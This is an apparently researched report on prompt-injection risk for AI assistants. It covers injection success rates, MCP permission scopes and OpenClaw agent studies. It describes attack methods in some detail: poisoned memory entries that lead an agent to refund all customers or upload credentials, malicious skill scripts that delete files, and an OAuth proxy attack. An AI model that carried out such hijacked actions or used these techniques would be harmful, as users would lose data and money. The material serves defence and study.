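| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | Gray Swan's 1,810 fixed attacks | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's 1,810 fixed attacks | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
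| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Small models with special training, November 2026 | Attacks rewritten after each failure, on 40 hard tasks | About 250 | Up to 10% |

The Astra figures, and the 27.0% for its predecessor, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). TechRepublic gives the August figure in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and warns that it measures success in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. Cross (2026) reports the October figure in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If GPT-6 Sol took the same test as Astra, attacks on it succeeded almost 14 times as often, although the two models belong to the same generation. People who connect a mailbox to an assistant may not know which of the two models it uses.

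OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-Red, to find injections automatically. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the arena that Dziemian and colleagues had used, compared with 13% for human testers. Against an attacker this strong, 0.21% is an impressive result. But OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train Astra, so the test partly measures how well Astra handles a familiar kind of attacker.

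In a more independent check, the security company Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026 and tried them in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. The attacks' success rate against Astra rose to 8.5% over 15 tries. The attacks predated Astra's release and stayed the same, so they were not tailored to its weaknesses. An attacker who could revise attacks after seeing Astra's responses might succeed more often.

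The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for the previous Claude model. Comparing this directly with Astra's 8.5% is risky because the attack sets or settings must have differed. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate after 15 tries was 20.0% in the July figures that Schneier relayed and 27.0% in OpenAI's card. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third, which favours Opus 5, though a comparison through a third model is only rough.

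The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence that the attack success rate is low, but it doesn't prove it is zero. If each scenario were one independent trial and the true rate were 2%, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

Results also depend on how the agent works. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures, summarised by VentureBeat, for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. An assistant that operates a webmail page is closer to the second setting. Newer models do better, but a single figure for prompt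 injection can still hide a gap like this between settings.

Tests with fixed attacks can make a model look nearly immune to prompt injection when it is not. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an example from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They trained small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked there on an unprotected model, so the increase reflects tasks that were harder to defend as well as attackers who adapted.

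An attack success rate means little without the rate at which the agent completes ordinary tasks, because some hardened agents learn to quit whenever anything looks suspicious. Quitting stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. The models in this study avoided that problem, and one completed slightly more ordinary tasks after its training (64.95%) than before (61.86%).

Security vendors report that attacks still succeed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that does not invalidate the attacks that worked.

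In one test, OpenAI placed an agent near a simulated message board full of improper instructions, including some to disclose private information, and repeatedly revised the setup to draw the agent in. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra never followed them, though it still interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

In a separate test of workplace tasks, Astra disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.5% of cases, even with instructions about when to ask the user first. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, using ambiguous requests and confusingly similar files, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary office work.

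### Repeated attempts

Suppose an injection succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, which is better than any per-attempt rate in the table. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 0.001, n = 1,000:
1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 ≈ 63%
```

At Astra's average of 0.21% against OpenAI's attacker, the same formula gives even odds after about 330 attempts.

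Independence is a strong assumption, and measurements of real models don't fit it well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model after one, ten and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. The last column below shows the formula's predictions based on the one-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
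|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts and far too high at 100. It is also too high for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate in the July figures was 3.1%. If attempts were independent, that rate would grow to about 38% over 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

This is probably because a model handles some situations reliably and others badly, which an average hides. In an extreme case, a rate of 0.1% could mean that the model always fails in one scenario out of 1,000 and never fails in the other 999. An attacker would then need only one email in that scenario, while no number of attempts would work in the others.

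Many attempts are also less varied than they appear. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers compared two automated attack tools on the same small model. One succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. When the researchers retrained the model on each collection, the larger one gave the weaker defence. New attacks then hijacked up to 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the smaller collection. The same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. According to Help Net Security, the researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. Rewording a trick that the model already recognises may add little to an attacker's chance of success.

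Adaptation has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that the thousandth email is no more likely to work than the first, but an attacker who can see the results will drop what failed and build on what nearly worked. Someone with an account on the same assistant can practise on it in private and send the victim only the finished attack. However, the vendor may notice a flood of strange messages and block the sender, or replace the model partway through the attack. Even if the model follows the injected instructions, the attack still has to reach the data and get it out, so the chance of theft is lower than the chance that the model complies.

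An attacker can also email many people once each instead of trying the same person again. If a million people each receive one email, and their assistants follow its instructions 0.1% of the time on average, the expected number of assistants that follow them is 1,000. This average is the same even if the assistants' responses are correlated, but correlation changes how the total varies. If the assistants all run the same model, an attack may fail almost everywhere or work on far more than 1,000 of them.

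## The Model Context Protocol and its permissions (2024–2026)

The damage a successful injection can do depends on the assistant's permissions. Many assistants now get these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard and reports more than 950 services in Claude's directory and 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the download count doesn't measure the number of users because automated systems make many such downloads.

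Without a shared protocol, ten assistants and ten services could need 100 separate connections. With MCP, each service needs one MCP server, a program that offers the service's operations to assistants. Each assistant needs an MCP client, the part of the harness that sends requests to those servers.

### From tool list to result

To find the booking email in the flight example, an assistant would go through four steps.

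1. **Discovery.** The user gives the assistant the address of an MCP server for their mail. The client can ask it which protocol versions and features it supports.
2. **Tool list.** The client requests the list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and the harness puts these into the model's input.
3. **Tool call.** The model produces a call to a tool, perhaps one named `search_mail`, and the client sends it.
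4. **Result.** The server runs the search and returns the emails or an error. The harness adds this to the model's input.

With some required fields left out, the request in step 3 looks like this:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_mail

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_mail",
            "arguments": {"query": "flight booking"}}}
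```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, requires servers to control access to their tools. An assistant can comply with the protocol without letting a person deny a tool call or showing the user a call's arguments before sending it, because *Tools* only recommends these steps. Seeing the arguments lets the user spot data going to the wrong place.

A server may leave tools out of the list if the user's token doesn't permit them, but it still has to check every call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks by default treat exposing a tool as authorizing its use. A user who lets an assistant use a "send email" tool hasn't approved every email it might send.

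Tools can also carry annotations describing their effects. Clients must not trust these unless they trust the server, since a malicious server could describe a destructive tool as harmless.

### Consent, tokens and scopes

Authorization is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes an OAuth-based procedure for servers on the web. A server on the user's own computer normally takes its credentials from the environment it starts in. It runs with the same privileges as the client, and OAuth scopes do not restrict it.

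1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and should name the scopes the client needs. The refusal also leads the client to the authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request names the scopes and the MCP server that the token is for. It also contains a scrambled version of a secret that the client has just generated.
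3. The user logs in and sees a consent screen.
4. If the user agrees, the browser brings a one-time code back to the client.
5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server and that its scopes cover the operation.

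A scope is a short label such as `files:read`. Each service defines its own scopes, so MCP can carry them but can't narrow them.

The specification recommends that clients start with few scopes and request more as they need them. For example, if an assistant with `files:read` tries to save a boarding pass, the server rejects the call and reports that it requires `files:write`. The client then sends the user back to the consent screen and retries the call afterward. The client requests the new scope together with all its earlier ones, because a token with only the new scope would break other tasks.

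This procedure does not revoke `files:write` after the assistant has saved the boarding pass, so permissions accumulate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each use from keeping an agent's privileges minimal over its lifetime. Even if each request for more access is reasonable, the agent may end up with far more access than its current task requires.

A client can also get too much access at the start. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't judge a specialised service's scopes, so the user should decide on the consent screen. But only about one person in six looked at the permissions in the Android studies, which suggests that many users may not review them here either. The guide does tell servers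 to advertise only a minimal set of scopes, and it warns that anyone who steals a token with every scope can get into unrelated data.

Similarly, when a server refuses a call, it can name only the scope that the call needs or add others that the client will probably need soon. The guide recommends including scopes that are commonly used together, which spares the user some interruptions but gives the token broader access.

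### Why a server must not pass its token on

Each token is bound to one MCP server, and other servers must reject it. Otherwise, a malicious weather server could use the token an assistant sent it to open the user's mail. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection depends on the authorization server supporting it.

Many MCP servers are intermediaries. A company's server might offer mail tools to assistants and carry out the calls through Gmail's API. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the assistant's token to Google, though that would be the simplest approach. If it did, Gmail would have to accept tokens issued for another server, so a stolen token could work in several places. Google's logs might also attribute the requests to the wrong program, and the assistant could get around any limits the company's server was supposed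 to enforce.

The company's server must instead get a second token from Google in its own name, and the assistant never receives that token. The user consents once to the assistant using the company's server, and again, on Google's page, to that server using Gmail.

This separation lets the company offer less access than Google gives it. Its server might have permission to read the whole mailbox but provide only a tool that finds travel bookings. The user then depends on the company's code to enforce the limit and on its security to protect a token for the whole mailbox.

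An intermediary of this kind, called a proxy, can also become a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. The guide describes an attack that doesn't involve a language model at all:

1. A user connects an assistant to their mail through a proxy. The mail service knows the proxy by one fixed ID, whichever assistant is using it. It leaves a cookie in the user's browser recording that the user has approved that ID.
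2. An attacker registers a program with the proxy as a new client and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts the login procedure for this new client, and the user clicks it.
4. The mail service recognises the proxy's ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends a one-time code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the mail account as the user.

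The user had approved the proxy, so the mail service's check was correct, but the user had never approved the attacker's program. Proxies must therefore show their own consent screen for each new client before they send the user to the mail service. The screen must name the client, the scopes and the return address.

### How the rules developed

| Version | Changes to permissions |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First version, without a standard login procedure |
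| March 2025 | OAuth-based authorization for servers on the web |
| June 2025 | Tokens bound to one server; servers can ask the user questions during a task |
| November 2025 | Servers can send users to a web page for passwords and payments; gradual requests for scopes |
| July 2026 | No sessions; operation names in headers; new confirmation procedure; stricter checks on who issued a login |

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already covered the confused deputy problem in June 2025. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says that the latest authorization changes apply established OAuth practice to agents and that none is a fundamentally new concept. The larger changes in July 2026 were to how requests are transmitted.

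### What gateways gained in July 2026

In the older versions, a client and a web-based server first agreed on a protocol version and features. The server could then assign a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. A service running on several machines had to either share its session records among them or keep sending each client to the same machine.

The new version has no sessions. Every request carries the protocol version, the client's features and any access token, so a gateway can evaluate each request without data from earlier ones.

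Gateways previously had to parse the body of a request to learn which operation it contained. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the operation's name must now also appear in the headers, the short labelled lines at the top of a web request. A gateway can therefore allow `search_mail` and block `delete_mail` by reading only the headers.

Because a request gives the tool's name in both its header and its body, an attacker could put `search_mail` in the header and `delete_mail` in the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires any server that processes the body to reject requests in which the two names differ. Earlier versions of the protocol had no such rule, so gateways that rely on the headers should refuse requests made under those versions.

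An operation's name isn't enough to determine whether a particular call is safe, since `send_mail` can send the flight confirmation to a friend or to a thief. A server may also have the client copy selected arguments into the headers, but the specification advises against this for personal data because equipment along the route can read headers. An email address is personal data, so a gateway that restricts recipients will usually still have to read the request body.

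Without sessions, a server that has to keep data such as a shopping basket between calls gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. The specification calls this identifier "a name, not a capability", which in Hardy's terms means that possessing it should confer no rights. The server has to check on each call that the basket belongs to the user, or anyone who guesses the identifier could change someone else's order.

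### Asking the user to confirm

A server sometimes needs an answer from the user before it can finish a call. In MCP, requesting this answer is called elicitation. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to have users confirm queries that would delete data and the cost of new projects.

Servers used to send questions for the user over a connection that the client held open. Now the server answers the tool call with a result marked `input_required`, containing a question such as "Delete 3 files?" The client shows it to the user and sends the original call again with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol release candidate lets servers ask questions only while handling a client's request, which previous versions merely recommended, so users should never get a question unrelated to something they or their agent started.

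According to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the user can accept, decline or dismiss a server's request for information, and the client must show which server sent it. Servers may use forms for ordinary information, but must send the user to a web page for passwords, payment details and other credentials, so that these never pass through the client or the model.

Because the server writes the confirmation question, the confirmation protects well against an agent's mistake but poorly against a dishonest server. The server also relies on the client to show the question to a person, and nothing in the answer proves that a human gave it.

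Resending a call can also repeat its effects. TinyFish's company newsletter *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that performing an operation twice has the same effect as performing it once. If a server starts sending an email, pauses for input and starts again after receiving it, a careless implementation could send the email twice. A lost connection creates a similar problem, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to issue the request again as a new one, even though the first may already have taken effect.

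### Checking who issued a login

An assistant that connects to many services deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to hand over a one-time code that an honest authorization server issued. Under the July 2026 rules, the client records which authorization server it is sending the user to. When the code comes back, the client checks this record against the issuer named in the reply and stops if they differ. The check works only if the honest server includes its issuer identifier in the reply, which the specification recommends but doesn't yet require.

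The new version also discourages dynamic registration, which lets any program register itself as a client and which the proxy attack exploits. The replacement identifies a client by a web address where its developer publishes a description. This proves who controls the address but not which program on the user's computer receives the code, so a malicious local program can still pose as a well-known assistant. The old method still works for now, so proxies that support it need a consent screen for each client.

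In companies, the person who consents may not be the person whose mail the assistant reads. Anthropic describes an extension that lets an administrator authorize a connector once for employees, who receive it when they first log in.

### One booking email, the whole mailbox

These procedures establish which client has which scopes, but the service decides how much each scope covers. Google lists the scopes for Gmail, including these:

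| Scope | What it allows | Google's category |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, but not message bodies | Restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | View messages and settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.send` | Send email | Sensitive |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently without using the trash | Restricted |

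The flight assistant needs `gmail.readonly` to find and read one booking email, but that scope also lets it read the password resets, medical letters and tax documents in the same mailbox. None of Gmail's scopes limits reading to one sender, one label or the past week. `gmail.metadata` would be enough only if the airline put the booking reference in the subject line.

Emailing the confirmation to the friend requires `gmail.send`, which doesn't restrict the recipient. These two scopes give the assistant all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

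Google offers narrower scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. One scope lets an add-on view the current message when the user interacts with the add-on, and Google puts this scope in the least sensitive of its three categories. The scope resembles a powerbox and has the same drawback, which is that the user has to find the booking email first.

Google reviews apps that request sensitive or restricted scopes, and those that keep restricted data on their own servers must also pass a security assessment. These checks may exclude careless or dishonest developers, but a hijacked assistant from a careful developer can still read the whole mailbox. Google also classes sending as less sensitive than reading, although sending is how an injected instruction would usually get the data out.

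### Computing the smallest set of scopes

Even when scopes are coarse, an assistant can avoid requesting more of them than it needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that works out the smallest set for a task automatically. It arranges an application's scopes in a hierarchy, in which one scope sits above another if it permits everything the other does and more. It then looks for the least costly set of scopes that permits every planned tool call. In simplified form, the problem is:

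```
minimise     the sum of c(s) over the chosen scopes s
subject to   every planned tool call is permitted
             by at least one chosen scope
```

The cost *c*(*s*) is higher for scopes that permit more. For the flight, `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.modify` and the full-access scope all permit reading the booking. `gmail.modify` also permits sending the confirmation, so the assistant would need only that one scope. But it would also let the assistant alter existing messages, which neither `gmail.readonly` nor `gmail.send` allows. Those two scopes together therefore give the assistant less access than `gmail.modify` alone.

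Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic tasks based on ten real applications. It added 1–6% to the time taken by an ordinary agent and kept permissions smaller than methods that relied on a language model to choose them. MiniScope can therefore prevent needless access with little delay, but it can't create scopes that a service doesn't offer. For the flight, the smallest set of scopes it can find still gives access to the whole mailbox. The calculation also starts from a plan, so if an injected instruction adds a call to the plan, MiniScope will include the scopes needed for that call.

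A single smallest set doesn't always exist. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. A program that wants to read a project's basic details can use either of two scopes:

| Scope | Operations permitted | Services covered | Can write to BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | No |

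The first is better if the main worry is damage, and the second exposes far more to a thief. Neither contains the other, so which one counts as smaller depends on which risk matters more.

Xu checked how common this is, using the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. About 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% for Google. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so real assistants may meet such cases more or less often. MiniScope uses its costs to choose a set in these cases, and Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their answer is unique. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the request.

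Xu's results are more encouraging for requesting scopes gradually. In 23,448 simulated Google workflows, requesting the smallest scope at each step produced the smallest set of scopes for the whole workflow about 99% of the time. An assistant on Google's services therefore rarely has to plan a whole task in advance to avoid excess permissions, but it still has to give up its permissions afterwards.

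Language models can also choose scopes reasonably well when they see a list. The six leading models Xu tested picked a set of scopes with no smaller alternative in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1% of decisions, though, another option matched or beat the model's choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Choosing a tool mid-task seems harder. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often used a more powerful tool than necessary, especially after a temporary failure. For example, an agent whose read-only search times out may try a tool with more access because it works.

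### Finer permissions from a Solid server

A personal data store can offer narrower permissions because its owner decides about individual files. Inrupt's *MCP Service*, the documentation for a product that connects AI agents to Solid data, describes four tools, each with its own scope:

| Tool | Purpose | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| `requestAccess` | Ask the owner for access to a file or folder | `mcp:access-request:write` |
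| `checkAccessRequestStatus` | See whether the owner has answered | `mcp:access-request:read` |
| `hasMatchingAccessGrant` | Look for a grant that already covers the file | `mcp:access-grant:read` |
| `getResource` | Read the file | `mcp:storage:read` |

Suppose an expenses agent wants the receipts in Maria's pod. It first gets a token under its own identity, unlike the expenses app in the earlier example, which acted as Maria. It then calls `requestAccess` with the address of the receipts folder, Maria's identifier and a link describing the purpose. Maria reviews the request and approves or refuses it.

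The agent checks the status until it changes from "pending" to "granted", confirms that the grant matches and calls `getResource`. The server then checks that the scope permits the agent to use the reading tool and that Maria's grant covers the file. With Gmail, the `gmail.readonly` scope alone permits reading and covers every message.

Inrupt, the product's vendor, says that the server checks access on every read and that revoking a grant takes effect immediately. However, the server cannot check that the agent uses the receipts only for the stated purpose.

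The agent can request a file only if it knows the file's address, and none of the four tools searches a pod. Maria could approve a folder called "travel", but someone or something would first have to put the booking there. The service is also read-only for now, so an agent couldn't use it to save a boarding pass. Vana, another company that offers people a server for their own data, also limits assistants to reading. Read-only access stops agents from changing the data, but they can still leak what they read.

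### What scopes leave open

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limiting an agent's privileges requires deciding which tools it can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments are acceptable, how much data a tool should return and how much authority the agent may pass to a helper. Scopes mostly cover kinds of operation, so the server, the harness or a gateway has to handle the rest.

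A scope doesn't control where data goes after the assistant reads it. `gmail.readonly` lets the flight assistant read a passport number, and `gmail.send` lets it send email. Neither scope records that the number came from a private document or that only the airline should receive it. Enforcing that restriction requires tracking the number after the assistant reads it.

Assistants are also limited by what services choose to expose. If Google created a scope for mail from one sender, MiniScope could select it and a consent screen could display it. Until then, an MCP server that offers this restriction has to hold a token for much more of the mailbox and filter the messages itself. An airline could offer a scope for checking in to one booking. If it has no interface for assistants, the agent has to use the website while logged in as the passenger, which also lets it change the seat or cancel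 the flight.

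## OpenClaw and agents with unrestricted access (2026)

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, mostly without scopes. It can do nearly everything the owner can do there, including reading files, running programs and using any website its browser is logged in to. If an airline has no interface for assistants, OpenClaw can try to check its owner in through the ordinary web page.

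The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in late 2025. Willison traced its names through the project's history and found that it began on 24 November as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, then became Clawdbot, Moltbot and, in January 2026, OpenClaw. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by late February. Stars measure interest more than use, but *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deployed copies at over 220,000.

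### From a chat message to an action

Owners talk to OpenClaw through chat apps they already use, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or iMessage. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe what happens to a message:

1. It reaches a program called the gateway, which runs on the owner's machine.
2. The gateway assembles the model's input from the message, the chat history, the installed skills and the tools the agent may use.
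3. The gateway sends this input to a language model, often a commercial one such as Claude or Gemini.
4. OpenClaw carries out the model's tool calls until the task is finished or fails.
5. The gateway sends the answer back to the chat app.

OpenClaw's gateway is therefore mainly a message router and part of the harness, whereas Muse's Sentinel has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. OpenClaw's gateway checks who may talk to the agent and lets the owner take tools away. But if the agent has a tool for sending email, the gateway doesn't by itself check whether a particular email should go to its recipient.

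The agent keeps its memory in ordinary text files. `MEMORY.md` holds facts it has learned and the owner's preferences, `USER.md` holds a profile of the owner, and three more files describe the agent's persona, values and working rules. OpenClaw loads these files at the start of every session, and the agent edits them as it works, so the owner may only have to mention a preference, such as aisle seats, once.

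A skill adds an ability to the agent. It is a folder containing a text file, `SKILL.md`, with instructions for the model, and often scripts for the computer to run. Owners can write their own skills or install other people's from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

### What the defaults allow

OpenClaw's default settings do more to limit who can contact the agent than what the agent can do. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code and is ignored until the owner approves it. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

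Once the agent accepts a message, it can run any command on the owner's computer without asking. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls this setting "YOLO mode". OpenClaw can run tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own files, but OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* lists this as off by default, so the agent has the same access to the computer as the owner's account. The agent can also send messages across different chat apps and conversations.

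OpenClaw's documentation page *Security* describes running commands without approval as intentional for a computer with one trusted owner. The developers also don't count a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since they can't fix the models OpenClaw runs. But the sandbox is off by default, so an attacker doesn't have to get past one unless the owner has changed that setting.

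The same page warns that pairing doesn't prevent injection, because hostile text can also arrive in emails, web pages and attachments. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test of 47 attack scenarios in which the default protections stopped only 17% on average.

### Attacks through stored memory

In the attacks on Bard, Copilot and Gemini, the planted text caused harm soon after the assistant read it. An agent that writes its own memory can also carry an attacker's text into later sessions.

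Wang, Tu and colleagues studied this on a working copy of OpenClaw, running on a Mac Mini and connected to a live Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe. They kept Stripe in test mode so that no real money moved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks, such as exposing a passport scan or psychiatric notes, and six were actions that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting recent emails or refunding all recent customers.

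One attack got the agent to record in `MEMORY.md` that the owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. In a later session, when asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded everyone without checking. Without that entry, it had asked for confirmation. Another attack added a false backup address to the owner's profile. When a later message asked the agent to copy some settings to the owner's backup location, the agent uploaded credentials to the attacker.

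The researchers tried to produce each outcome with the agent's files untouched, then with altered memory, altered identity files (the owner's profile, persona and rules) or an added malicious skill. They ran every case five times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| Model | Files untouched | Altered memory | Altered identity | Malicious skill |
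|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.6 was the hardest to attack, but altering its files still made the attacks at least three times as successful.

These figures are better evidence of what a false memory can do than of how easily a stranger can plant one. The test software sent its prompts over Telegram, so the agent received them as chat messages from someone it was already talking to. Between 75% and 100% of attempts to write a false entry into `MEMORY.md` worked, depending on the model. The same text in a stranger's email would probably succeed less often. However, Zheng and colleagues cite another experiment in which multi-step attacks left lasting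 backdoors in the agent's workspace 95.5% of the time, even with models that were good at resisting a single injected message. They blame defences that don't track where the text in sensitive files came from.

Attacks through skills succeeded far more often when the malicious part was code rather than text. Opus 4.6 carried out harmful instructions written in `SKILL.md` in 3.3% of runs, but attacks that put the harm in a script worked every time. The model can refuse to follow instructions it reads, but a script can run without the model ever looking at it. In one test, a skill for looking up internet addresses gave the right answer while its script deleted the agent's entire workspace in the background. Script attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4, at 77.1%, because it sometimes opened the script first and refused to run it.

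OpenClaw has since added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra in September, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Astra resists injected text much better than its predecessor, so the figures for memory and identity may be too high for an owner who uses it. That resistance won't help with scripts unless the model reads them before running them.

### Which attacks the defences stopped

Wang, Tu and colleagues then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst. They added warnings to the agent's memory, such as a note that refunds are irreversible. They added rules to its instructions, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. They also installed GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before each action. The table gives the attack success rate under each defence.

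| Defence | Files untouched | Altered memory | Altered identity | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Warnings in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in instructions | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist before acting | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist stopped most of the memory and identity attacks, probably because it made the model evaluate the action itself instead of giving it more text to weigh against the false memory. It worked only if OpenClaw loaded it at the start of the session. When it was merely installed, the agent rarely used it. The checklist did little against malicious skills, again because a script can run without the model evaluating it. An attacker who knew about the checklist could also write false memories designed to satisfy it.

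A fourth defence was to instruct the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of legitimate changes that got through, such as noting a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, so the models were not distinguishing good changes from bad ones. The researchers conclude that protecting the files effectively stops the agent from learning. That seems too pessimistic, since an owner who is asked can approve the good changes. However, the owner would have to answer many more questions and notice that the refund habit was false.

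### The model and the software around it

Several companies, mostly in China, have released their own versions of OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw and five of these versions on 205 cases in 13 categories. The categories follow the stages of a break-in, from looking around a computer to stealing credentials, sending data out and destroying files.

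Attacks succeeded least often against MiniMax's MaxClaw, at 16.0%, and OpenClaw itself, at 19.4%. The rates were 29.6% for Volcano Engine's ArkClaw, 40.8% for Moonshot's KimiClaw and 49.5% for Zhipu's AutoClaw. Tencent's QClaw had the highest rate, at 54.9%, and attempts to extract credentials from it succeeded 85.7% of the time. The agents ran on different models, so this ranking doesn't show which company wrote the safest software.

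The researchers ran OpenClaw on both GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, so comparing those results isolates the effect of the model. KimiClaw also uses Kimi K2.5, so comparing it with OpenClaw on that model isolates the effect of the software. The table shows the number of successful attacks.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials (14 cases) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
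| Running malicious code (12) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Spreading to other computers (12) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Sending data out (15) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All 13 categories (205) | 40 | 50 | 84 |

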